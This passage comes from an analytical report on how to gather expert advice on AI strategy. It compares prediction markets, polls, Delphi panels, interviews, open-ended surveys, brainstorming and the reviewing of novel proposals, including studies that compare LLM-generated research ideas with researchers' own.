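| Team polls, pooled by formula | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

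On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.215 is equivalent to always giving the right answer a 67% chance, and 0.156 to always giving it 72%. Replacing the ordinary crowd with superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2% of an earlier season, improved the score by about 21%. The difference between markets and polls was about a third as large and could have been due to chance. Even a simple average of the superforecasters' poll forecasts was 15% more accurate than the ordinary crowd's forecasts pooled with the full formula.

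The experiment behind these figures was not fully randomised. Most superforecasters chose their format or stayed in the kind they already knew, so the comparison between formats is weaker for them than for ordinary forecasters. Unlike the markets in the 2017 paper, these markets used software that was always ready to buy or sell, so traders did not have to find a partner. In a randomised test with more than 1,300 people, Atanasov and colleagues found that this design produced more accurate prices than the older one, especially on questions with few traders. The better design may partly explain why the polls' lead shrank, and it shows that accuracy can vary within a single format.

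A funder who wants forecasts of events in the next year or so should therefore spend more effort on finding people with good records than on choosing between a market and a poll. That advice depends on having many past questions with known answers, because the funder needs them to identify good forecasters.

### Delphi against meetings and averages

Most experiments on Delphi are older and smaller. In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright counted five studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups, one in which they were less accurate, two ties, and one in which the result depended on the task. When Graefe and Armstrong left out two papers that did not measure accuracy on numerical questions, the count fell to three studies in favor of Delphi and one against.

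By count, Delphi's advantage is clearer over simple averages of individual answers, which it beat in twelve studies and lost to in two, with no substantial difference in two more. But only five of the twelve reported statistically significant gains, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. In the other seven, Delphi did better on most questions, only under certain conditions, or by too little to rule out chance. The count also leaves out the size of each gain. Rowe and Wright recommend Delphi over both alternatives, but warn that it may not be worth the time and expense unless even a small gain in accuracy matters. The half-point gain in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment is consistent with that warning.

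### Why Delphi helps when it does

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s to draw on a group's combined knowledge without the social pressure of a meeting, where junior members may keep quiet and a forceful speaker can sway the others. Panellists answer anonymously, which reduces the influence of status and lets them change their minds without embarrassment.

The experiments provide little evidence about how much rank affects meetings, because students who have just met have no bosses to defer to. Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse in real organisations, where people have ranks. But Rowe and Wright suggest that members of a real committee may be better than students at deciding whom to believe, because they care about the outcome and know something about one another's strengths. Good chairing may also help. In one study that Rowe and Wright cite, groups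 whose leaders had been taught how to run a discussion did better than Delphi groups on a measure that combined the quality of a solution with the group's acceptance of it.

Delphi can also improve accuracy because people who know less change their answers more. Suppose the true value is 100. One panellist knows the subject and says 100, while two others guess 130 and 160, so the average is 130. Once the panel sees the average, the informed panellist doesn't move, but the guessers move halfway towards it, which leaves one at 130 and brings the other down to 145. The new average is 125, and further rounds would bring it closer to 100. If all three had moved halfway, the average would have stayed at 130, so a panel's answers can converge without becoming more accurate.

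Rowe and Wright found some evidence for this account in an experiment published in 1996. Panellists who were more accurate in the first round changed their estimates less in later rounds, which pulled the group's average towards the truth. Another possible explanation is that the least confident people change their estimates, whether or not they know less. If so, Delphi would help only when the more confident panellists also know more, and a confident panellist who was wrong would pull the group away from the truth. The evidence on confidence is mixed.

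The kind of feedback also matters. In the same experiment, some panellists saw the group's average or median, some saw other people's reasons, and some answered again without any feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their answers less often, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. The larger changes in the other two conditions did not tend to improve accuracy. Bolger and Wright likewise regard sharing reasons as the key to useful changes of opinion in Delphi. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, say that written reasons also reassure users who distrust the "black box" of a market price, but caution that group pressure can still produce conformity in Delphi.

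### How far the results carry over to AI strategy

Delphi depends on some panellists knowing more than others. In a 1971 study that Rowe and Wright describe, staff of a computing company and naval personnel estimated facts inside and outside their own fields. Over successive rounds, their accuracy rose on questions in their field and fell on the others. Some experts probably know more than others about questions such as how often a given AI model helps novices with a biology task. But nobody has had the feedback needed to become reliably better than the rest at estimating the chance of a disaster decades away, so panellists who refuse to change their estimates may just be stubborn.

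The type of question also matters. A 1975 study found Delphi more accurate than ordinary groups on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts, although the forecasts may just have been harder. Another study found that successive rounds improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. Formats that let people share information should also help more when people know different things. Graefe and Armstrong chose questions on which their students had much the same knowledge, so their experiment may understate how much these formats could help a panel that mixes biologists, security specialists and machine learning researchers.

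The gap is wider for recommendations than for forecasts. An estimate of the share of Americans over 65 can be checked against the true figure, but advice to fund outside testing before training new researchers can't, because it depends partly on the adviser's values. Panellists who move towards those who won't change their answers may be adopting someone else's values instead of learning a fact. The experiments also offer almost no evidence about which formats help experts find options. Delphi's original design begins with an open round in which experts say which issues matter, but Rowe and Wright report that experimental studies always skip it and start with fixed questions.

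No published study appears to randomly assign AI experts to different formats and compare what they recommend. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, all 272 experts went through the same Delphi procedure. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used a two-round Delphi to bring out disagreements about governance among 29 European AI experts. Neither study can show what the same people would have advised in an interview or a market. Practitioners do compare formats, but from experience rather than controlled comparisons. For example, *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* points out that a badly worded survey question loses all the information it was meant to collect, whereas interviews give a fuller picture of how people reason.

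Comparing several formats on the same task is difficult because experts are scarce. When people influence one another's answers, researchers have to compare groups instead of individuals. If all 272 experts from the Delphi study of AI risks worked in groups of five, they would form 54 groups, which is 13 or 14 for each of four formats. Graefe and Armstrong had 11 groups per format and could not distinguish the formats by overall accuracy, even with correct answers to check against.

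An experiment comparing interviews with surveys would be easier, because each expert answers alone and counts as a separate data point. Researchers could randomly assign half the experts to an interview about how to spend the $10 million and half to a survey with a fixed list of projects. Comparing which projects each half put first would show how much the advice depends on the format. To learn which format gives better advice, the researchers would also need experts to forecast what the projects would achieve, and a funder willing to pay for some of the projects and measure the results.

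## Interviews and open-ended questions

Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence on interviews and open-ended questions comes from studies in which researchers interviewed a group of experts, or had them write answers in their own words, and then identified what the answers had in common. Organisers make more decisions with these methods than with a fixed list, and those decisions can change the result.

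### How an interview becomes advice

The main interview studies on AI strategy are semi-structured, which means the interviewer prepares a list of questions but can reword them, skip some and ask follow-ups.

Researchers begin by choosing whom to invite, and many also use snowball sampling, in which participants suggest other people to interview. This method finds people who have thought hard about an obscure subject, but a group built from one another's contacts may share assumptions that outsiders would question.

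Interviewers often read out definitions so that everyone talks about the same thing, but participants don't always go along with them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person. Participants often criticised the definition, or named a question they found more interesting and answered that instead.

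Follow-up questions can produce opinions that people did not hold before. McLean often had to push participants to describe a concrete way AI might cause a catastrophe. When McLean asked one of them, Richard Ngo, how setting up good research institutions would help, Ngo replied, "I can make up answers to this, but I mostly try not to." Other participants may have made up answers, and a reader can't tell which opinions they held before the interview.

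Interviewers also decide which questions to skip with each person. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 for *Interviews*, a collection of transcripts and analysis. Of the 55 who answered a question about working on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), 13 were potentially interested. But Gates was less likely to ask this of people who had already rejected the arguments for worrying about advanced AI, so the share among all 97 was probably lower.

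After the interviews, the researcher transcribes the recordings and codes them, which means attaching a label, such as "fears competition between companies", to each passage that expresses that idea. The researcher then groups similar labels into themes and counts the transcripts in which each theme appears. Two people may label the same passage differently, so careful researchers have two coders work separately and report how often they agree.

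### Twenty-five researchers on automated AI research

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Some researchers expect an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better successor faster than the last.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. The 14 core questions covered, in order, how AI might speed up research, what companies would do with such systems, and risks and remedies.

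Twenty of the 25 participants regarded the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, found in 18 transcripts, was that faster AI progress makes every other danger worse. In 17 transcripts, participants feared that regulators and other institutions would adapt too slowly. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove.

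Participants disagreed about red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. Many who doubted red lines preferred transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all participants favoured transparency measures.

### Testing the counts

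The figure of 20 out of 25 comes from a sample that Field and colleagues chose for its connection with the subject. They found seven people by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and eight through conference workshops on topics such as self-improving models. The other ten came through referrals and through contacts made at a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also funded the study.

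To find dissent, the team contacted both critics and defenders of the intelligence explosion, and asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them. But nearly everyone in the group had already found the subject worth some of their time, and one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been from about 60% to 90%.

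The order of the questions may have raised the figure too. Before asking about risks, the interviewer asked whether participants had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems learn to improve themselves faster than people can follow, and summarised it for those who had not. The interviewer also defined an intelligence explosion as a process that eventually needs no human intervention. Participants then said how worried they were about automated research compared with other AI risks, but the interviewer did not ask them to list or rank those other risks. So 20 people agreed that a danger they had been discussing for most of the interview was among the worst, which is weaker evidence than if they had named it unprompted.

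Participants may also have had different technologies in mind. Field and colleagues defined the technology as AI systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to the development of leading models. They chose this broad wording to avoid steering people towards one scenario, but it could cover both a good coding assistant and a full replacement for human researchers.

Field coded the themes alone, so there is no measure of how often a second coder would have agreed. For four charts of participants' positions, including one on how seriously they took this risk, the team had the AI model Claude read and categorize each transcript. Some of the published counts are hard to reconcile. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for internal use. In the results section, 20 people gave a clear answer, of whom ten expected companies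 to keep such systems internal, six gave a mixed answer and four expected public release. The abstract also lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but according to the results section it came up in only six transcripts.

The reported near-agreement on transparency has the least support. According to the results section, five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds. Others may have liked transparency without preferring it to red lines, but the paper gives no count to support "almost all". *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), which describes the same interviews for a wider audience, makes an even stronger claim, that interviewees "universally agreed" that the government and the public need to see more of what AI companies are doing.

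The prepared interview questions included one that named red lines and an optional one about what could go wrong with a treaty against AI systems improving themselves. None named transparency, so participants had less reason to look for its faults. But several of the five brought it up without being asked about it directly, which is better evidence of what they believe than their agreement with an interviewer's suggestion would be.

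### Two earlier series

McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Among other questions, McLean asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say what the community had done. The answers varied widely, and some experts gave more than one.

| What prevented the catastrophe | Participants who proposed it | Participants who objected or were unenthusiastic |
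|---|---|---|
| Technical solutions, such as safety tests | 8 | None reported |
| Regulation | 7 | 2 |
| A safety mindset among AI developers | 6 | None reported |
| Better scientific understanding | 4 | None reported |
| Slowing AI development | 3 | 1 |

The question assumes that the AI safety community saved the world, so someone who thought luck or the AI companies would decide the outcome had no natural place to say so. McLean also asked which research direction would reduce the risk most. The most popular answer was mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, with six votes in favour but two against.

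Participants' views on slowing AI development looked different when the question changed. When McLean asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made, three participants criticised campaigning for a pause and only one supported a pause. These views could be consistent, since a person can want slower progress and still think the campaign was a mistake. But a reader who saw the answers to only one of the questions could easily misjudge the group.

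Everyone McLean interviewed already took the idea of existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Gates's sample was closer to the field as a whole, because 92 of the 97 were chosen at random from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences. Gates mostly asked for reactions to arguments instead of plans. One argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the interviews, 55 people called this argument valid and 58 called it invalid. Only 95 people responded to it, so at least 18 did both, whereas a survey would have recorded one answer from each.

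### One open question, thousands of answers

An open-ended survey question can reach far more people than interviews, but the researcher can't ask respondents what they meant. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of AI researchers that included such a question. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Of these, 3,718 contained an answer to "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

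One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 draft categories. The team refined these to 51 and coded every answer by hand, with up to three categories for each. Respondents most often mentioned malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people will use it.

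The ranking depends partly on how the team divided answers into categories. Besides the 3.4%, another 4.0% worried about aligning or controlling AI, 2.0% about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% about AI being unsafe in some unspecified way, and 1.0% about people losing agency or meaning. If these groups did not overlap, they would add up to 12%, more than any single category. That total is too high, since some of these people had smaller problems in mind. But the direct question in the AI Impacts survey covers "severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, so 3.4% is too narrow to compare with it.

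Malicious use and misuse would likewise have come to as much as 20% if the team had merged them. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. Karanam also notes that few people who mentioned misuse described a specific case. They might have meant a student cheating in an exam or a terrorist designing a virus, and a single follow-up question in an interview would have settled which they meant.

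Surveys that ask directly about extinction produce very different results. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave extinction a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the wording. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 78% of the AI experts who responded agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied.

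These surveys reached different people, which could account for some of the gap. AI Impacts wrote to authors at six leading venues and heard from 15%. The London team wrote to a broader group, including scientists who apply AI in other fields, and analysed answers from about 4%. Among the London respondents, 5% of those who thought human-level AI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Any recruitment method that favours people who think human-level AI inevitable will therefore raise the share who name either one.

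*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi et al., 2024) avoids this problem because the same group answered both open-ended and agree-or-disagree questions. It asked 273 students for their biggest concerns about generative AI, and nine of the written answers were about extinction. Yet about 40% of the students agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

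### Does a direct question plant the worry?

Critics of direct questions think answers to open-ended questions are closer to what researchers believe. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts survey, by asking for the probability of a catastrophe, excludes other ways of thinking about risk. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, told Scientific American that the survey encourages speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that this distracts from urgent present problems.

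Giving people a list of answers can have the same effect as asking a direct question. Ferrario and Stantcheva warn in *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns* that multiple-choice questions may lead people to pick answers they would not have thought of themselves.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask researchers about existential risk, though not only about that. AI Impacts also points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. This makes it less likely that an early mention of extinction influenced answers throughout the survey. But all respondents still had to give a number for the risk of extinction, including those who would never have raised it themselves.

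A stronger reply is that what comes to mind first is not always what people judge most important. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, because it is already happening. The London survey also gave researchers a list of possible harms and let them tick as many as they liked. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 77% ticked misinformation and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent. In the blank box, 8.8% wrote about misinformation and 4.0% about privacy. Since the blank box missed most of the researchers who see misinformation as a problem, the 3.4% figure for extinction does not show that only one in thirty takes that risk seriously.

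Even when people choose from a list, their main worries can differ from their ratings of severity. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts chose the three AI risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth of 24 risks by this measure but twentieth by severity. One possible reason is that some risks come to mind more easily. Another is that experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could choose their top concerns from the whole list.

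Still, the open answers are informative. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found in an experiment that open-ended comments do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. AI Impacts itself acknowledges that AI researchers commonly seem more worried about issues other than extinction. The 3.4% is good evidence that few researchers had extinction uppermost in their minds in mid-2024, before reasoning models arrived, but poor evidence of how likely they think extinction is or how much money they would spend to prevent it.

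An organiser who wants to ask both open and closed questions should ask the open ones first, because a question that mentions extinction may influence what people write afterwards.

### Where interviews help most

Interviews are most useful for finding out why people hold a view. A survey of Field's 25 participants might have shown that many expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves. The interviews also gave a reason. One participant estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. If so, a company gains more by using the system than by renting it out. This suggests to regulators that rules which apply only when a company releases a model to the public may miss the most capable models.

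They also bring out objections to popular measures. A rating survey might have given red lines a middling score, whereas Field's participants explained what was wrong with them:

- A precise threshold, such as a test score, is easy to enforce but may not match the danger. As one participant put it, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk.
- Governments would struggle to verify that companies and other countries were complying.
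- A limit set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would be useless.

To address the second objection, Field recommends funding research on how to verify AI treaties, because without it no country could enforce a limit on AI development.

New options come up in the same way. One of McLean's participants wanted governments to have emergency powers to shut down data centres if an AI system tried to seize power. Another pointed out that engineers design data centres to keep running through power cuts, so building a quick off-switch is itself a research problem. Salganik's *Wiki surveys* describes a 1979 experiment that suggests how much a fixed list can miss. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they most wanted in a job, using an open question and a closed one with five choices. Nearly 60% of the answers to the open question fell outside those five choices.

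Salganik also helped develop a format that combines the two. In a survey for the New York City mayor's office, people repeatedly chose the better of two ideas for a greener city and could add their own. The office started with 25 ideas and participants contributed 464. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from participants, so a survey limited to the original 25 would have missed them. This doesn't mean the public's ideas were better on average, since they greatly outnumbered the office's.

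Counts from interviews can't show how many experts support an option. McLean warns that people who didn't raise a view did not necessarily disagree with it, because not every topic came up in every interview. Seven of the 17 interviewees proposed regulation, two were unenthusiastic, and eight did not take a clear position. Support among them could therefore have been anywhere from 41% to 88%, and they may not resemble other experts. To get a usable percentage, the organiser has to put the options from the interviews to a larger group, in the same words for everyone.

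## Experiments on how new ideas are produced and judged

Interviews can bring up options that no list contains, but someone then has to judge proposals that nobody has tried. People use the term "novelty bias" both for overrating a proposal because it is new and for underrating it for the same reason. Experiments have produced evidence of both errors, so it matters which one a format encourages.

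Many new ideas are bad, so a low score for a new idea is not in itself an error. To show bias, researchers need evidence of what the idea was worth, which they rarely have. *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?* distinguishes ideas that are new to the whole field from ideas that are new only to the person judging them. Inspections modelled on nuclear arms control would be new to many machine learning researchers but familiar to a diplomat.

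### Thinking alone and thinking together

In an influential 1957 book, Osborn claimed that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. The groups followed the rules of brainstorming: produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on other people's, and don't criticise. A year later, Taylor, Berry and Block compared groups of four with sets of four people who had worked alone. They pooled each set's ideas and counted duplicates once. The sets produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups.

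*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such comparisons. People working alone did better in 18, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, German school students spent 15 minutes suggesting how to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. When the students expected the researchers to assess them individually, four people working alone produced 84 ideas together, of which about 13 counted as good for their originality and feasibility. Live groups produced 32, of which 3 were good. The average idea was no better in either setting, so people working alone had more good ideas mainly because they had more ideas.

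The cause might have been laziness, fear of criticism, or having to wait while others spoke. To isolate the effect of waiting, Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms with microphones and lights that showed when someone else in their group of four was talking. The students had 15 minutes to suggest ways to reduce unemployment.

| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Live group | 56 |
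| Separate rooms, waiting for silence, able to hear the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for silence, unable to hear the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, told to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106 |

Having to wait to speak cut the number of ideas by more than half, even when students could not hear the others. Talk filled only 73% of the session in the live groups, so they did not run short of time. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed in *Production blocking and idea generation* that a delay between having an idea and saying it interferes with thinking up more. Each condition had only three groups, but the difference was large, and a later review, *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, also treats turn-taking as a major cause of the loss.

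Fear of judgment also led people to produce fewer ideas, even when they worked alone. In another of the experiments, students who heard nothing about being judged averaged about 46 ideas per topic. Those who believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, or that psychology classes would watch the recording, averaged about 26. An expert who hopes for a grant from the person asking the questions may hold back in the same way.

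These participants were students who had fifteen minutes and no special knowledge of the topic. AI experts may arrive with ideas they have spent years developing, which they are unlikely to forget while waiting a minute to speak. Discussion may also improve an idea once it is proposed, which a count of ideas does not measure. Still, collecting written proposals before a workshop takes little effort, and the open first round of a Delphi study serves the same purpose.

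### Proposals marked down for being new

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) helped run a real grant competition at an American medical school to study how experts judge new proposals (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*). The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. Each of 142 medical researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals for likely impact, from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them.

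To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team calculated what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. The expected score of the most novel proposal was 2.67 points lower than that of the least novel, a difference of about one standard deviation of all the scores. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty, so the evaluators seem to have preferred moderately novel proposals.

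The team could randomise who scored a proposal, but not how novel it was. To separate novelty from quality, they adjusted for topic, the author's publication record and features such as length. They could do this for 689 of the 2,130 scores. They could not rule out that very novel research has lower average returns. An earlier version of the study, which Innovation Growth Lab summarises, found that doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of the novelty penalty.

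The study also separates proposals that are new to the evaluator from proposals that are new to everyone. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, and the closest scored about one point lower than the most distant. This may be because specialists notice more flaws. The result comes directly from the random assignment, so it is stronger evidence than the result on novelty. Funders may therefore be too generous to proposals from unfamiliar fields, while specialists may be too harsh on proposals that are new to everyone.

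Some evidence suggests that reviewers are wrong to penalise novelty. Zhuang and Acuna (2019) analysed 920,000 publications from 170,000 American research grants and found that more novel grants led to more citations. But they could follow only funded proposals. If reviewers are hard on novel proposals, those that get through may be unusually good, and the result is weak evidence about the ones they rejected.

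The penalty for novelty may also depend on when experts see the work. The University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022) describes a study of 49 journals in the life and physical sciences that found no bias against novel manuscripts, which report largely complete research. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) offers a possible reason. A scientist who privately expects a surprising result can do the study and show it to reviewers, but reviewers of a proposal have only their own expectations to go on. Most advice on AI strategy is given at the proposal stage.

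### Other people's scores

Grant panels often let reviewers see one another's opinions. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of this in two medical grant competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw a range of scores that the researchers had made up but presented as other reviewers' scores. The evaluators could then change their own score, which was out of 8 in one competition and 9 in the other.

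Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points relative to those who saw similar scores, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Lane and colleagues conclude that criticism has more influence than praise. In their written explanations, evaluators who saw lower scores also more often discussed the proposal's quality, especially its weaknesses, while those who saw higher scores more often said they were confident in their first judgment.

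The gap is less certain than these averages suggest. Evaluators who had given very high scores could see only lower or similar ones, and those who had given very low scores could see only higher or similar ones. Among evaluators with middling scores, who could have seen either, the cut was 0.63 and the rise 0.56, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers compared the same evaluator's responses to different proposals, the gap widened again, with a cut of 0.91 and a rise of 0.51.

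The experiment did not vary novelty, so the link to new ideas is indirect. New ideas would suffer more from this effect if they attracted more mixed scores. Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot found in five studies that people disagreed more about more unusual items. According to Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas*, the studies used business pitches from a television show, films, abstract art and unusual sandwiches, among other things. Johnson told the University of Utah that people read mixed reviews as a bad sign when they should expect them for anything new. Yet Boudreau and colleagues found no more disagreement about highly novel medical proposals than about the rest, so the pattern may not hold for specialists scoring technical work.

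Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) note in *Choose Your Moments* that funding agencies typically rank proposals by average score, which works against ideas that divide reviewers. In their experiment, biomedical researchers choosing between hypothetical projects preferred those on which reviewers disagreed more. The bias against divisive ideas may therefore come partly from averaging scores rather than from scientists' own preferences.

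### Proposals marked up for being new

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Linking the Divergent and Convergent Processes of Collaborative Creativity*, groups proposed ideas and voted on them. The odds of receiving a vote were 1.77 times as high for novel ideas as for others. The preference was weaker in groups made up entirely of people with high expertise, who voted for 31% of the highly novel ideas, compared with 38% in low-expertise groups and 40% in mixed groups.

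The best-known case in AI research is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which compared researchers' ideas with a language model's. Each of 49 researchers wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, most of them near-duplicates, and ranked the distinct ones. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style so that reviewers could not tell them apart by their prose. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals.

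Reviewers scored the model's ideas at 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' at 4.84. The researchers' ideas scored slightly higher on feasibility, 6.61 to 6.34, but that difference could be due to chance. Overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Part of the correlation with novelty may arise because reviewers who like an idea are more willing to call it novel.

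The comparison probably favored the model slightly, because 37 of the 49 researchers came up with their idea specifically for the study and, on average, they rated it about the middle of their past work. Reviewers also agreed poorly. Si and colleagues split them in half and found that the two halves agreed on the best and worst ideas 56% of the time, against 50% by chance and 66% in a similar test of finished papers at a major machine learning conference. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports that the same person can score identical text differently when asked twice, and that this inconsistency is greater on harder tasks.

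*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the high scores were deserved by having 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea within topics they had chosen and was not told whether it came from a person or the model. The researchers each spent about 100 hours on experiments and a short paper, which other experts reviewed, also without knowing the idea's source.

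| Average score out of 10 | Researchers' ideas, as proposals | Researchers' ideas, carried out | Model's ideas, as proposals | Model's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas lost their lead on every measure and ended slightly behind the human ideas, though with so few projects the final gap could be due to chance. Their scores fell further than those of the human ideas, by too much for chance to explain. Even their novelty score dropped by a point, although doing an experiment cannot make an idea less new. Stricter reviewing does not explain the drop, because the human ideas' scores barely changed except for the overall score. The first reviewers had probably overrated how new the model's ideas were, and many had also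 assumed that the proposed method would work.

Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to the quality of current models' ideas. They are still useful evidence about reviewers, who gave the highest marks to proposals that did no better in practice.

The ideas in these studies were less radical, which may explain why the reviewers rewarded novelty when the medical researchers penalized it. Each idea had to be a prompting method that a researcher could test within three months, which probably put the ideas in the range where the medical scores also rose with novelty.

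### Predictions for each format

None of these experiments compared interviews, ratings and markets, so the following are predictions.

Interviews are likely to favour new ideas, because the interviewer hears a proposal before anyone has tested it, often knows less about the field than the speaker, and has no specialist present to point out flaws. The speaker may also offer fewer ideas if the interviewer seems to be judging them. An interviewer could reduce both problems by asking for all the speaker's ideas before discussing any, then asking other specialists what is wrong with the most attractive ones.

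Unfamiliar proposals are likely to lose out when ratings are averaged. Suppose five experts rate the plan to pay lawyers for a standard access contract. Three who have waited months for access give it 5 out of 5, and two who have never dealt with the problem give it 2 and 1. The average is 3.6, below the 3.9 for training new researchers, although most of the experts gave the plan the top rating. A funder who sees the individual ratings can ask the two sceptics whether they know of a flaw in the plan or are just unfamiliar with the problem.

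Delphi feedback could lower such a proposal's average score further, but probably not by much. If half a panel scored it 8 out of 9 and the other half 2, the average would be 5. If the supporters then cut their scores by 0.76 and the sceptics raised theirs by 0.45, the average would fall to about 4.85, which would matter only near the cut-off for funding.

In structured judgment and forecasting tournaments, experts are asked what a project would achieve, which should leave them less room to reward novelty for its own sake. In the 2024 comparison, reviewers' ratings of expected effectiveness were only half as strongly associated with novelty as their overall scores. But the effectiveness ratings were also too optimistic about the model's ideas, so asking a precise question does not by itself correct for untested assumptions.

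Markets can only price ideas that someone has written into a contract. Once a contract exists, a trader who thinks others undervalue a new idea can profit by buying it, so prices should penalise novelty less than averaged ratings do. That incentive is weak if the contract takes many years to pay out.

The two studies of prompting ideas come closest to a test among AI safety researchers, because safety was one of their seven topics. But only 5 of the 49 human proposals and 6 of the 43 completed projects were about safety, and all of those were technical methods rather than plans for spending money. A direct test among funders could give them all the same proposal but tell a random half that several groups already work on it and the other half that nobody has tried it. A difference in scores would not prove bias, since a funder has good reason to value an untried project differently. As with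 the comparison of interviews and surveys, someone would have to fund some of the projects and measure the results, this time including projects with low scores.

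## Rating a list of risks or measures: surveys and Delphi rounds

Organisers who give every expert the same written list can count how many support each item. But they have to write the list and decide what kind of answer the experts can give, and both affect the resulting advice.

### Agreeing that a measure would help

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They sent a survey to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. Each expert said how much they agreed with 50 statements about what these companies should do. All but one of the respondents (98%) at least somewhat agreed with five practices:

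- assessing the risks of a model before releasing it
- testing models for dangerous capabilities
- having outside organisations audit models
- placing safety restrictions on how people use models
- red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave

This result helps a government that wants to know which rules few experts would oppose, but it is less useful to a funder, because five practices tie for first place. Respondents didn't have to choose between the 50 statements, so they could agree with all of them. And an expert who thinks audits would halve the risk may tick the same box as one who thinks they would cut it by 1%.

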